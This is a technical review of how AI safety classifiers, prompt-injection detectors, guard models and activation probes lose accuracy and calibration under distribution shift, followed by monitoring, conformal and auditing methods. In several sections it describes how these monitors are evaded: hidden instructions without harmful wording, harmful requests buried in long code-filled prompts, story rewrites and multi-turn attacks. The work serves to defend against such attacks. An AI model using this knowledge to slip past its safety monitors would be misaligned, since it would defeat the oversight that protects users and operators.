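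The share of attacks that the detectors missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but their average confidence that a missed attack was safe was always between 0.99 and 1.00. All three detectors missed instructions that change the chatbot's behaviour without any harmful wording, such as an instruction to answer in code. In a controlled experiment, Biswas found that the detectors react more to harmful content than to a hidden instruction. Like the linear classifier, they classify an attack as safe when it lacks the familiar words.

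Biswas's figures need some care. A missed attack is one that scores below the threshold, so if the threshold is close to zero, the detector's confidence in its misses must be close to 1. Biswas also contrasts a Prompt-Guard-2 detector's calibration error of 0.062 on a collection of 838 documents, 60 of them attacks, with its error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. But a detector that gave every document a score of 0.072, the share of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated on the whole collection and still have an error of 0.928 on the attacks alone.

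The detector was still overconfident. Its scores were close to 0 or 1, so an error of 0.907 means it missed about 54 of the 60 attacks, giving them scores near 0. Almost all of the 778 harmless documents also scored near 0, so about 6% of the documents it scored as almost certainly safe contained an attack.

### A safety classifier at PAN 2026

Validation data usually come from the same source as the training data, so testing on them does not reveal a shift. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) gives a recent example from PAN, a series of text analysis competitions. One task was to read a question and an AI model's written reasoning and decide whether the reasoning was safe. The training examples averaged 40 to 56 steps and were all in one language, while the test examples averaged five steps and were in more than 15 languages.

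The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Random guessing scores about 0.5 when the labels are equally common.

| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Rule that looks for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees on 28 features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

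The table shows that XLM-RoBERTa, which had the best validation score, came second of the four methods on the test, not last as Condrey claims. Validation still ranked the better two methods above the other two, but it made them look far better than they were.

Condrey's work on a related task, telling human solutions from AI ones, suggests one reason for such failures. The heading "Final Answer" appeared in 94% of the training texts Condrey examined and in none of the test texts. A feature that never occurs can't contribute to a score, so the classifier returns its default output for a text without evidence. In the weapon-word example, that default was "safe" with a confidence of 0.95. Condrey measured F1 but not calibration, so we don't know whether XLM-RoBERTa's confidence fell along with its accuracy.

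Condrey's final system scored 0.660 on the test. It used large language models to judge whether the question was harmful, and a list of phrases in 22 languages to recognise refusals. Whether a question is harmful and whether it was refused depend little on the length of the reasoning.

### Probes that read a model's internal activations

To avoid the cost of a separate guard model, some developers use an activation probe, a small classifier whose inputs are the internal values (activations) of the chatbot's own language model. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the training collections, but they recognised only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two unseen collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, depending on the language model and the training data. They were still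 79% to 95% accurate on unseen harmless requests, so they mostly failed by calling harmful requests safe.

To find out what the probes had learned, the team replaced only the harmful part of each request, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When the team also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Even naive Bayes was mostly more than 95% accurate on data similar to its training data, so the probes' high accuracy on such data is weak evidence that they recognise harm.

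Each of these probes learned from only one harmful and one harmless collection. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 collections with 105,000 texts and left out one collection at a time for testing. The results were much better, but still well below those on familiar data. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC (the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one) was 0.996 in ordinary tests and 0.912 on unseen collections. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Another classifier used the activations to identify which collection a text came from with up to 97% accuracy, so a probe can easily learn to recognise collections instead of harm.

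Fomin also reports detection at two thresholds, which gives some idea of the probes' confidence on unseen collections. The figures are percentages.

| Type of text | Score above 0.5 | Score above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 69.7 | 64.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 71.2 | 59.5 |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 66.7 | 53.1 |
| Harmless texts (false alarms) | 6.8 | 3.7 |

More than half of the false alarms had a score above 0.9. Even so, in a sample with equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless texts, 94% of the texts with such scores would be jailbreaks, which roughly matches the scores. If only 1% of the texts in the sample were jailbreaks, that share would fall to 14%. For this probe, the change in prevalence would reduce the accuracy of high scores more than the change of collection did. Low scores would be less reliable than high ones in the balanced sample, where about 24% of the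 texts scoring below 0.5 would be jailbreaks.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found that a probe separates unseen attacks from benign inputs better when a short instruction asks the language model to classify the input. The instruction raised AUC by up to about four points. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". They stress that the instruction improves the ranking of texts but does not recalibrate the scores.

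### The effect of length

A text can become unfamiliar to a classifier just by getting longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of them on short prompts, then hid harmful requests in very long prompts filled with code. The table gives percentages for five designs.

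| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention (weighted average) | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Sum of 20 highest-token scores | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens can hide a harmful request in a long input. Suppose the request has 200 tokens with average log-odds of 5, so on its own it scores 0.993. If it is surrounded by 99,800 tokens of code that average −5, the overall average is −4.98 and the score falls to 0.007, although the correct label is still "harmful". Using the highest token scores instead can cause false alarms on long inputs, because among a million harmless tokens a few are likely to look suspicious.

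Training on long prompts solved this problem but made training cost 22 times as much. A probe that used short windows of tokens solved most of it without long training data. Neither method worked well on all the other shifts. The probe with short windows still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story.

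### Detectors that grow old

These tests swap one collection for another, a more abrupt change than a service normally sees from week to week. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tracked change over time using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

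This decline is much slower than the tests on unseen collections would suggest. The dataset consists of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared publicly, and new ones often resembled old ones. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector. The change was gradual enough that the detector could train on its own predictions. Retraining it every week on new prompts labeled this way cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues warn that this fails for completely new attacks, because a detector that confidently labels an attack safe will then train on that mistake.

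### What happens when the underlying model is updated

A probe can also fail when the language model behind it is updated, even if users' texts stay the same. The probe's input is the model's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and an update changes those numbers. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) claim in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that tiny changes to an embedding are enough to ruin a safety classifier without a matching fall in its confidence.

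In one study, researchers used two models in Alibaba's Qwen family to produce embeddings of online comments, half of them toxic, and trained logistic regression on those embeddings. They then simulated an update to the models by altering the embeddings of the test comments and rescaling each one to length 1. The classifier's AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, no better than chance, and its accuracy fell to 51.7%. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

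Sahoo and colleagues describe a drift of 0.02 as a rotation of about 1 degree, but their formula for random noise implies a much larger change. In the formula, 0.02 is the typical change in each of the embedding's 896 coordinates, so the noise has a total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle is arctan(0.6), or about 31 degrees. The classifier held up well at drifts below 0.01, which is about 17 degrees by the same calculation, and was at chance by 0.028, about 40 degrees. If the formula describes what they did, the classifier tolerated moderate changes and failed under large ones.

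Another simulation by Sahoo and colleagues adds the same vector to every embedding. For a linear classifier, this adds the same constant to every comment's log-odds. That could push many scores over the threshold and reduce accuracy, but it can't change which of two comments scores higher, and AUC depends only on that order. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 could change the order, but only slightly, because the added vector is at most 0.15 long. Yet they report that AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.52 for every type of drift. Either the experiment differed from its description or it contains an error.

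The paper's explanation for the collapse does not work either. It calculates a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at a drift of 0.02 and says that classification falls to chance at around this level. At that ratio, noise would reverse the verdict on a typical comment only about 5% of the time. Elsewhere the paper puts the ratio near 1, at which noise would still reverse only about 16% of verdicts.

Several of the calibration figures also conflict:

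| Measure | In the text | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| ECE before drift | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| ECE at the largest drift | 22.6% | 26.9% |
| Accuracy of high-confidence verdicts after drift | 56% | 36% |
| Share of errors made with confidence above 0.8 | 72% | 80% (calculated from other figures) |

The experiments used two different maximum drifts, which might explain the two middle rows. This can't explain why the values differ before any drift, but they may come from different models. The claim that training a model to follow instructions makes its embeddings about 20% harder to classify is also weak, because the model with this training had 4 billion parameters and the one without it had 0.6 billion.

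A classifier can still stay confident when it loses accuracy. Suppose a toxic comment has log-odds of 2, a score of 0.88, and a change in the embedding adds −5. The log-odds become −3, so the classifier now calls the comment safe with a confidence of 0.95. Noise can change the sign of the log-odds without making them small. But the size of the effect after a real update is unknown. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may alter embeddings differently, and they list the size of the drift in production as an open question. Their advice to retrain such classifiers whenever the underlying model changes is sensible even if the reported collapse is wrong, since nothing guarantees that an embedding coordinate means the same thing in two versions of a model.

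### When the old labels become wrong

In all these cases, the correct label for a given text stays the same. Piet and colleagues state this as an assumption, and it is reasonable for jailbreaks, which they define by what the prompt tries to do. But the correct label can change when a platform rewrites its rules. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this concept shift and describes it as generally hard to adapt to, because the relationship between text and label has changed in an unknown way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, lists updated safety criteria among the changes these models continually face.

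Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 prompts a 0.90 probability of being harmful, and 300 of them ask for help with online gambling. Under the platform's old rules, 270 of the gambling prompts and 630 of the others were harmful, so the scores were calibrated. The platform then allows gambling, and only the 630 others, or 63% of the group, still count as harmful. Because the prompts are the same, the average confidence doesn't change, and neither does the log p(text) that a generative classifier gives each prompt. Recalibrating on the old labelled examples would leave the score at 0.90, because those examples still carry the old labels.

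The prevalence correction doesn't help here. If the new rule lowers the share of harmful prompts from 50% to 40%, the correction changes every score of 0.90 to 0.86. That is far too high for the gambling prompts, which should drop to zero, and slightly too low for the other prompts, which should stay at 0.90.

A guard model that reads the rules along with the prompt, as Llama Guard does, has a better chance of keeping its confidence accurate when the rules change. The rules are part of its input, so a new rule is a new kind of input, and the old labels remain correct for the old rules. Whether its confidence is right under the new rule depends on how well it learned to apply rules it had not seen. A model can cope with unfamiliar subjects and still ignore a change in the rules. *UniGuard* (2026) tests models on new rules separately from new subjects or new formats.

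When the platform changes a rule, it knows which prompts are affected and can relabel the old gambling examples. It gets no such notice when a word changes meaning. If a harmless phrase becomes a code word for a drug, old examples that contain it were labelled correctly at the time but now train the classifier to give the wrong answer. As with the two populations that write identical prompts, the platform can't detect this from the texts alone. Adding more of the old examples makes the classifier more confident that the phrase is harmless.

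## Whether shifts can be detected and confidence repaired

Unlabelled texts can show that the traffic has changed, but not whether the classifier has become less accurate, because identical prompts from two populations can have different labels. An operator can therefore watch for changes, have people label some of the new texts, and use those labels to correct the classifier.

### Comparing recent scores with a reference sample

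The simplest monitor needs only the classifier's scores. The operator stores the scores of 100 ordinary prompts as a reference and compares them with the scores of the latest 100 prompts. For every possible score, the monitor calculates the share of each sample at or below it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest difference between the two shares.

| Score at or below | Reference prompts | Latest prompts | Difference |
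|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| 0.5 | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| 0.9 | 98% | 75% | 23 points |

The KS statistic here is 0.32 if no other score gives a larger difference. Even two samples of the same traffic differ a little by chance, so the operator first runs the monitor on ordinary traffic and sets the alarm threshold above nearly all the KS values recorded.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this monitor on Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller classifiers built on DeBERTa, an older language model. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. The five kinds were paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), long texts containing a harmful passage, public jailbreaks, and harmful prompts with a computer-generated suffix. Testing each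 classifier on each kind, with 20 random orderings and windows of 100 and 200 prompts, took 800 runs.

The monitor raised an alarm in every run, but Leong counts only 86.8% as detections. In the rest, it had either gone off before the new prompts arrived or also gone off on a matching stream without them. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Averaged over both windows, the delay varied with the classifier and the shift, from 24 prompts for a DeBERTa classifier on public jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard 3 on Singlish.

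Leong stresses that these tests measure how quickly the scores change, not whether accuracy falls. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so a classifier that judged every new prompt correctly would also have set off the alarm. The alarm also went off for the long texts, even though the classifiers saw only harmless material in 200 of the 300 because Leong's software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters.

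The monitor can also fail to flag a drop in accuracy. The attacks that Biswas's detectors missed scored near zero, as most ordinary traffic does, so attacks like these would hardly change the KS statistic.

Small shares of new prompts are hard to detect too. In a simulation, a new kind of prompt had to make up 20% of traffic before the KS monitor caught it in at least 80% of runs. An alternative called CUSUM keeps a running total of how far scores exceed their usual average, so small excesses add up. It caught a share of 4%, but took about 930 prompts. How often it raises false alarms is unclear, because on varied harmless traffic it did so nearly always in one of Leong's experiments and in 6.6% of streams in another.

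Varied traffic also causes false alarms in the KS monitor. Leong set the threshold for one DeBERTa classifier using a single collection of harmless prompts, then added harmless prompts from other sources, including code and creative writing. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator should therefore set the threshold on the service's own traffic, which requires no labels but does require a period that the operator believes was normal.

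### When a shift does no harm

Suppose a classifier is wrong about every prompt in slang, which makes up 10% of traffic, and right about everything else. If users switch from sports to cooking but use as much slang as before, nearly every prompt is on a new topic, yet accuracy stays at 90%. If slang rises to 20%, accuracy falls to 80%, although most of the traffic looks the same. Accuracy depends on how much of the traffic is the kind the classifier gets wrong, and a monitor can't identify that kind without labels.

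*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested how well monitors separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. The team used two models for tabular data, TabPFN and TabICL, which take labelled rows as input and predict the labels of new rows. They converted text and images into embeddings and treated each embedding as a row. Seven of the 14 shifts lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points and count as harmful.

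Their own monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the model's last layers to contradict the model's predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a set of old labelled items. If the new items resemble the old ones, these goals conflict and the loss on the old items stays high, but if they differ, the model can meet both goals and that loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is lower than in 95% of trials with ordinary batches.

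The table gives the percentage of trials in which each monitor responded correctly. The correct response is no alarm for the first three shifts and an alarm for the last.

| Monitor | Adult incomes (accuracy up 9.4 points) | Amazon reviews (down 1.5) | Bank marketing (down 4.4) | CivilComments (down 7.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of embeddings | 0 | 66 | 0 | 91 |
| Model's confidence | 0 | 78 | 0 | 100 |
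| CALD with TabPFN | 100 | 92 | 2 | 100 |
| CALD with TabICL | 100 | 87 | 0 | 99 |

On the income data, accuracy rose, yet both simpler monitors raised an alarm every time. CALD avoided that mistake but almost always gave a false alarm on the bank data. Nguyen and colleagues show that no monitor based only on features can raise alarms exactly when a shift does harm, for the same reason as in the slang example. The table probably overstates CALD's performance, because the team chose its learning rate for each dataset using data from the known shift, but they report that a fixed rate gives similar detection on average.

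These are not guard models, and CALD is not designed to handle attackers or changes in what counts as harmful. In moderation, an operator should treat an alarm as a reason to label some texts before changing anything.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

An operator might prefer conformal prediction, which can show from the start that a text is doubtful by giving it a set of labels instead of a single one. The method is designed so that the set contains the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

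The usual version, split conformal prediction, starts with labelled texts that the classifier was not trained on. The operator computes each text's nonconformity, which is one minus the probability the classifier gave the correct label. With 19 labelled texts and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 18th lowest nonconformity, because 18/(19 + 1) = 0.9. If the cut-off is 0.7, the operator keeps every label that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.3 for a new text.

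| Score of the new text | Labels kept | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | harmful | decide automatically |
| 0.60 | harmful and safe | send to a reviewer |
| 0.10 | safe | decide automatically |

If the cut-off is below 0.5, a text that scores near 0.5 can lose both labels, and the operator would also send it to a reviewer.

The guarantee follows from ranking. If the new text comes from the same population as the 19 labelled ones, its nonconformity is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. In 18 of those 20 cases it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the correct label. This holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated, although a poor classifier's sets contain both labels more often.

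The 90% guarantee holds only on average across all texts, so if 5% of texts are harmful, the sets could leave out the correct label for every one of them and still be right 95% of the time. The error rate among automatic decisions can also exceed 10%. If half of the texts keep both labels, their sets are always right, so all the errors fall on the other half, and up to 20% of the automatic decisions could be wrong.

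The ranking argument fails after a shift because a text from a new population is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. In Leong's tests, Llama Guard 3's prediction sets contained the correct label for 89% of prompts before the shift but for only 17.5% of paraphrased harmful prompts. Part of this drop comes from the design of the tests, since every calibration prompt was harmless. A cut-off fitted only on harmless prompts gives no guarantee for harmful ones, even when their wording is familiar.

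### Reweighting old examples to match new traffic

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends the method to traffic whose mix of texts has changed. Each calibration text gets a weight, the density ratio, which is how common that kind of text is in the new traffic divided by how common it was in the old.

Suppose 10% of old prompts contained slang and 40% of new ones do. Slang prompts get a weight of 40/10 = 4 and the others 60/90 = 0.67. Suppose also that ordinary prompts all have a nonconformity of 0.2 or less, while half of the slang prompts have 0.5 and half have 0.85. In the old traffic, 90% of prompts were at or below 0.2, so the cut-off was 0.2. After weighting, only 60% are, and the cut-off rises to 0.85 (ignoring a small correction for the new text). A prompt that scores 0.8 used to keep only the label "harmful". It now keeps both labels and goes to a reviewer, because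 reweighting restores the promised rate by keeping both labels on more prompts.

The guarantee has conditions that moderation often violates. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that each text's probability of being harmful must stay the same, and that the operator must know the density ratios or estimate them well. According to *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), the standard method also assumes that the new distribution does not depend on the training data. Attackers who adjust their prompts to get past a particular classifier break this assumption. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes a similar method for label shift, but it needs its own assumptions.

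The operator estimates the ratios by training a second classifier to tell new texts from old ones by their embeddings. If that classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a text a 0.8 probability of being new, the odds are 4 to 1 and the text's weight is 4. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

This failed for three of the four harm classifiers (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and one of the DeBERTa models). Their embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 numbers per text, and Leong had only a few hundred texts. With so many numbers, a linear classifier can nearly always separate two small groups, even arbitrary ones. When Leong split one set of harmless prompts at random, the second classifier told the halves apart with 94% accuracy on the prompts it was trained on, but did no better than chance on others. After a real shift, it separated old texts from new ones perfectly.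 It gave every old text an almost zero probability of being new, so every weight fell to 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, they had no effect, and the program ran without any sign of a problem.

For the other DeBERTa classifier, reweighting raised the share of paraphrased prompts whose sets contained the correct label from 39.5% to 78.5%. Leong then reduced each embedding from the two guard models to 32 numbers, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between texts as possible. On public jailbreaks, the share rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, the weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 they collapsed for both models.

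These gains may come from sets that contain both labels, which are always correct. Leong did not measure how many sets did. If most jailbreaks ended up with both labels, the method mainly sent them to a reviewer, which is safer than passing them but does not give an accurate probability of harm. Leong also did not repeat the 32-number test on the other shifts.

### Labelling after an alarm

Collecting fresh labels avoids the assumptions behind reweighting. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, propose a layer around a guard model that corrects its verdicts, monitors for shifts and requests labels only after an alarm. The layer has two small probes, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe". Each uses the guard model's internal values to estimate the probability that a verdict conflicts with the operator's written policy. The layer reverses any verdict that is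 more likely wrong than right.

Separate probes make sense because wrong "safe" verdicts and wrong "unsafe" verdicts have different signs. Separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a single shared probe did in all 60 paired comparisons. To get enough labels, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano apply the policy to every item. The table compares the verdicts before and after correction with those labels and with the original human labels, in per cent.

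| Guard model and data | Agreement with GPT-5-Nano | Agreement with human labels | Missed unsafe items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4 → 92.6 | 89.2 → 92.2 | 70.3 |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6 → 93.2 | 91.7 → 92.3 | 38.3 |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7 → 92.0 | 81.3 → 91.6 | 80.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3 → 94.3 | 95.0 → 94.6 | 34.6 |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2 → 94.5 | 98.7 → 95.7 | 29.1 |
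| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8 → 93.3 | 90.3 → 93.8 | 54.6 |

The layer moves every guard model towards GPT-5-Nano's judgement. Where a guard model already agreed with people more often than GPT-5-Nano did, the layer reduced that agreement. WildGuard's drop on WildGuardMix is the clearest case, though much of that collection is WildGuard's own training data.

On held-out data from the same collections, the probes' estimates had an expected calibration error of 1.1% to 1.4%, far below that of the guard models in the earlier tests. Fitting the probes took thousands of labels, and they need access to the guard model's internal values. When Sandoval and Topcu gave the probes only the confidence score, the share of Llama Guard 3's missed items that they caught on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 70.3% to 22.4%. The guard model's internal values evidently contain information about its mistakes that its confidence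 score does not.

The layer detects shifts by counting how often the probes flag a verdict as doubtful, and it raises an alarm if the count keeps rising. The test used Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix and ten categories of harm that the probes had not been trained on. The share of items from a new category rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The layer detected every category in all ten of that category's runs. The alarm came when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic, by which point about 420 of its items would have arrived. The layer also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 streams that contained no new category.

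A KS monitor on the guard model's ordinary scores did about as well. It caught all 100 shifts, slightly later, at a median of 13.4%, and gave no false alarms. The method of Garg and colleagues, which counts items below a confidence threshold, gave false alarms on all 90 clean streams because the share of items below the threshold was 7.3% in ordinary traffic, slightly higher than the 6.1% in the calibration data.

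After an alarm, the operator labels 300 recent items, refits the probes and tests them on another 300. The new probes pass if the share of unsafe items they catch is no more than 5 percentage points below its level before the shift, and the share of safe items they block is no more than 5 points above. If they fail, the operator adds 300 labels at a time, up to 1,200. If the probes still fail, the remaining option is to fine-tune the guard model.

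Of 100 shifts, 79 ended with new probes that passed the test, which took a median of 600 labels and a maximum of 1,500. The new probes caught more unsafe items than the old ones in 44 of the 79 cases, the same number in 27 and fewer in 8, so in many cases the old probes were probably good enough already. The test is also noisy. With 300 labels, the measured share of unsafe items caught has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, as large as the tolerance. Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the guard model in only one case, and there the model with updated probes but no fine-tuning also passed once they tested it on 2,820 items.

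Repeated shifts made detection harder because each successful update adds the new category to the reference traffic. In two of five longer trials, a later category raised no alarm because the reference already contained so much attack material. Without an alarm, the operator gets no labels and so would not learn whether the classifier was missing the new category.

### Sending doubtful items to moderators

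Reviewers can also check individual items every day. In Hu's tests, picking the least confident verdicts found more errors than picking at random, but an operator still has to decide how many to pick. A verdict is worth reviewing when the probability of an error, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of the review. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the operator should review every verdict with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. That requires confidence estimates that are accurate close to 100%, where guard models tend to be overconfident.

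Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, train a linear model to estimate this probability. A language model first judges the content and reports its confidence. It can also answer that the evidence is inconclusive or that the policy doesn't settle the case. The linear model combines these answers with the language model's token probabilities. An operator can send items with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and unclear rules to the policy writers.

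The second model ranked GPT-4o-mini's errors with an AUC of 0.93 on a text collection from OpenAI, compared with 0.84 for the best single measure of confidence. Results were mixed on videos in 12 languages, and the AUC for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 0.75 to 0.68. The method requires labels from the service's own content, about 3,500 for the text collection and 800 for the videos.

The reported savings need correcting. With GPT-4o-mini on text, trusting every verdict cost $127, and Bachar and colleagues report that their method reduced this to $38 by sending 148 items to reviewers. The test set had 150 errors, so each cost about $0.85. They set the cost of a review at 64% of that, or about $0.54, so the 148 reviews alone would cost $80. Their formula seems to count each avoided error twice, once by leaving it out of the losses and again as a saving. Working backwards from their figures,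 the method caught about 100 of the 150 errors, for a total cost of about $123. That is much less than the roughly $219 for the best single measure, but only slightly less than the $127 for using no reviewers. At these prices, a review saves money only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The same ranking would save more where errors cost far more than reviews.

Some items deserve review because people disagree about them, even if the model is sure of the majority view. In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) train one network to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. Conformal prediction gives a set of toxicity labels and a range for the disagreement, and moderators choose how much disagreement should trigger a review. The researchers report that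 a network trained on both tasks is better calibrated than separate models. The training data are expensive, though, because each item needs many annotators, and the researchers cite a recommendation of at least 12 to 15.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, avoid collecting those labels for training. They ask GPT-5.4-Nano to judge each comment from five points of view, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and compare the written reasons as well as the verdicts. Similar reasons with different verdicts suggest a conflict of values. In a test on 1,000 comments, the method identified the quarter that people disagreed on most, with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 when using only the split in verdicts and 0.61 when using a single model's stated confidence. The method takes five model runs per comment, and the test did not measure whether the verdicts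 were correct.

### How many labels an audit needs

Review queues leave out the harmful items that a classifier confidently passes, so an audit needs a random sample of passed items.

When a reviewer checks n random passed items and finds none harmful, the operator can set an upper limit on r, the true share of harmful items among those passed. The chance of finding none is (1 − r)ⁿ, and the operator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any r for which this chance is below 5%. For 300 items the limit is about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. The limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 items.

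Finding no harmful items in an audit of 300 passed prompts can be weak evidence that a classifier works. If 1% of all prompts are harmful and a broken classifier passes everything, the audit still has a 5% chance of finding none. Establishing that at most 0.1% of passed prompts are harmful is more useful, because at the same prevalence it means the classifier misses at most about 10% of harmful prompts.

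An audit of even a good classifier will often find harmful items among those it passed. If the classifier misses 5% of harmful prompts, about 0.05% of the passed items are harmful, and a sample of 3,000 has a 78% chance of containing at least one. Finding any harmful items raises the limits.

| Harmful items found | Limit with 300 labels | Limit with 3,000 labels | Labels needed for a limit of 0.1% |
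|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% | 6,300 |

If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and labels 60 items an hour, 300 labels cost $150 and 3,000 cost $1,500. A weekly audit of 3,000 items would cost $78,000 a year. Each result applies only to the traffic sampled, so the operator can't save money by pooling samples from before and after a shift.

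Checking "unsafe" verdicts takes far fewer labels than checking "safe" ones. If 80% of flagged items are harmful, 300 labels are enough to estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points. An operator can therefore quickly learn whether high scores are accurate, but will need much longer to learn whether very low scores are.

Prevalence also explains why 600 labels were often enough for Sandoval and Topcu. About a fifth of the items in their large test set were unsafe, and one of their 300-item checks contained 47 unsafe items. If 1% of traffic were harmful, 300 items would contain about three harmful ones, and finding 47 would take about 4,700 labels. Sampling more heavily from passed items with higher scores reduces the number of labels needed, but it does not help with attacks that score near zero.

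Reviewers' mistakes matter when harmful items are this rare. If a reviewer wrongly marks one safe item in 200 as harmful, a sample of 3,000 produces about 15 false positives, many more than the real finds. A second reviewer can check those 15 in a few minutes. Harmful items that the first reviewer misses are harder to correct for, because nobody looks at them again. If reviewers recognise only 80% of harmful items, an audit of 3,000 that finds none supports an upper limit of 0.125% on the harmful share, not 0.1%.
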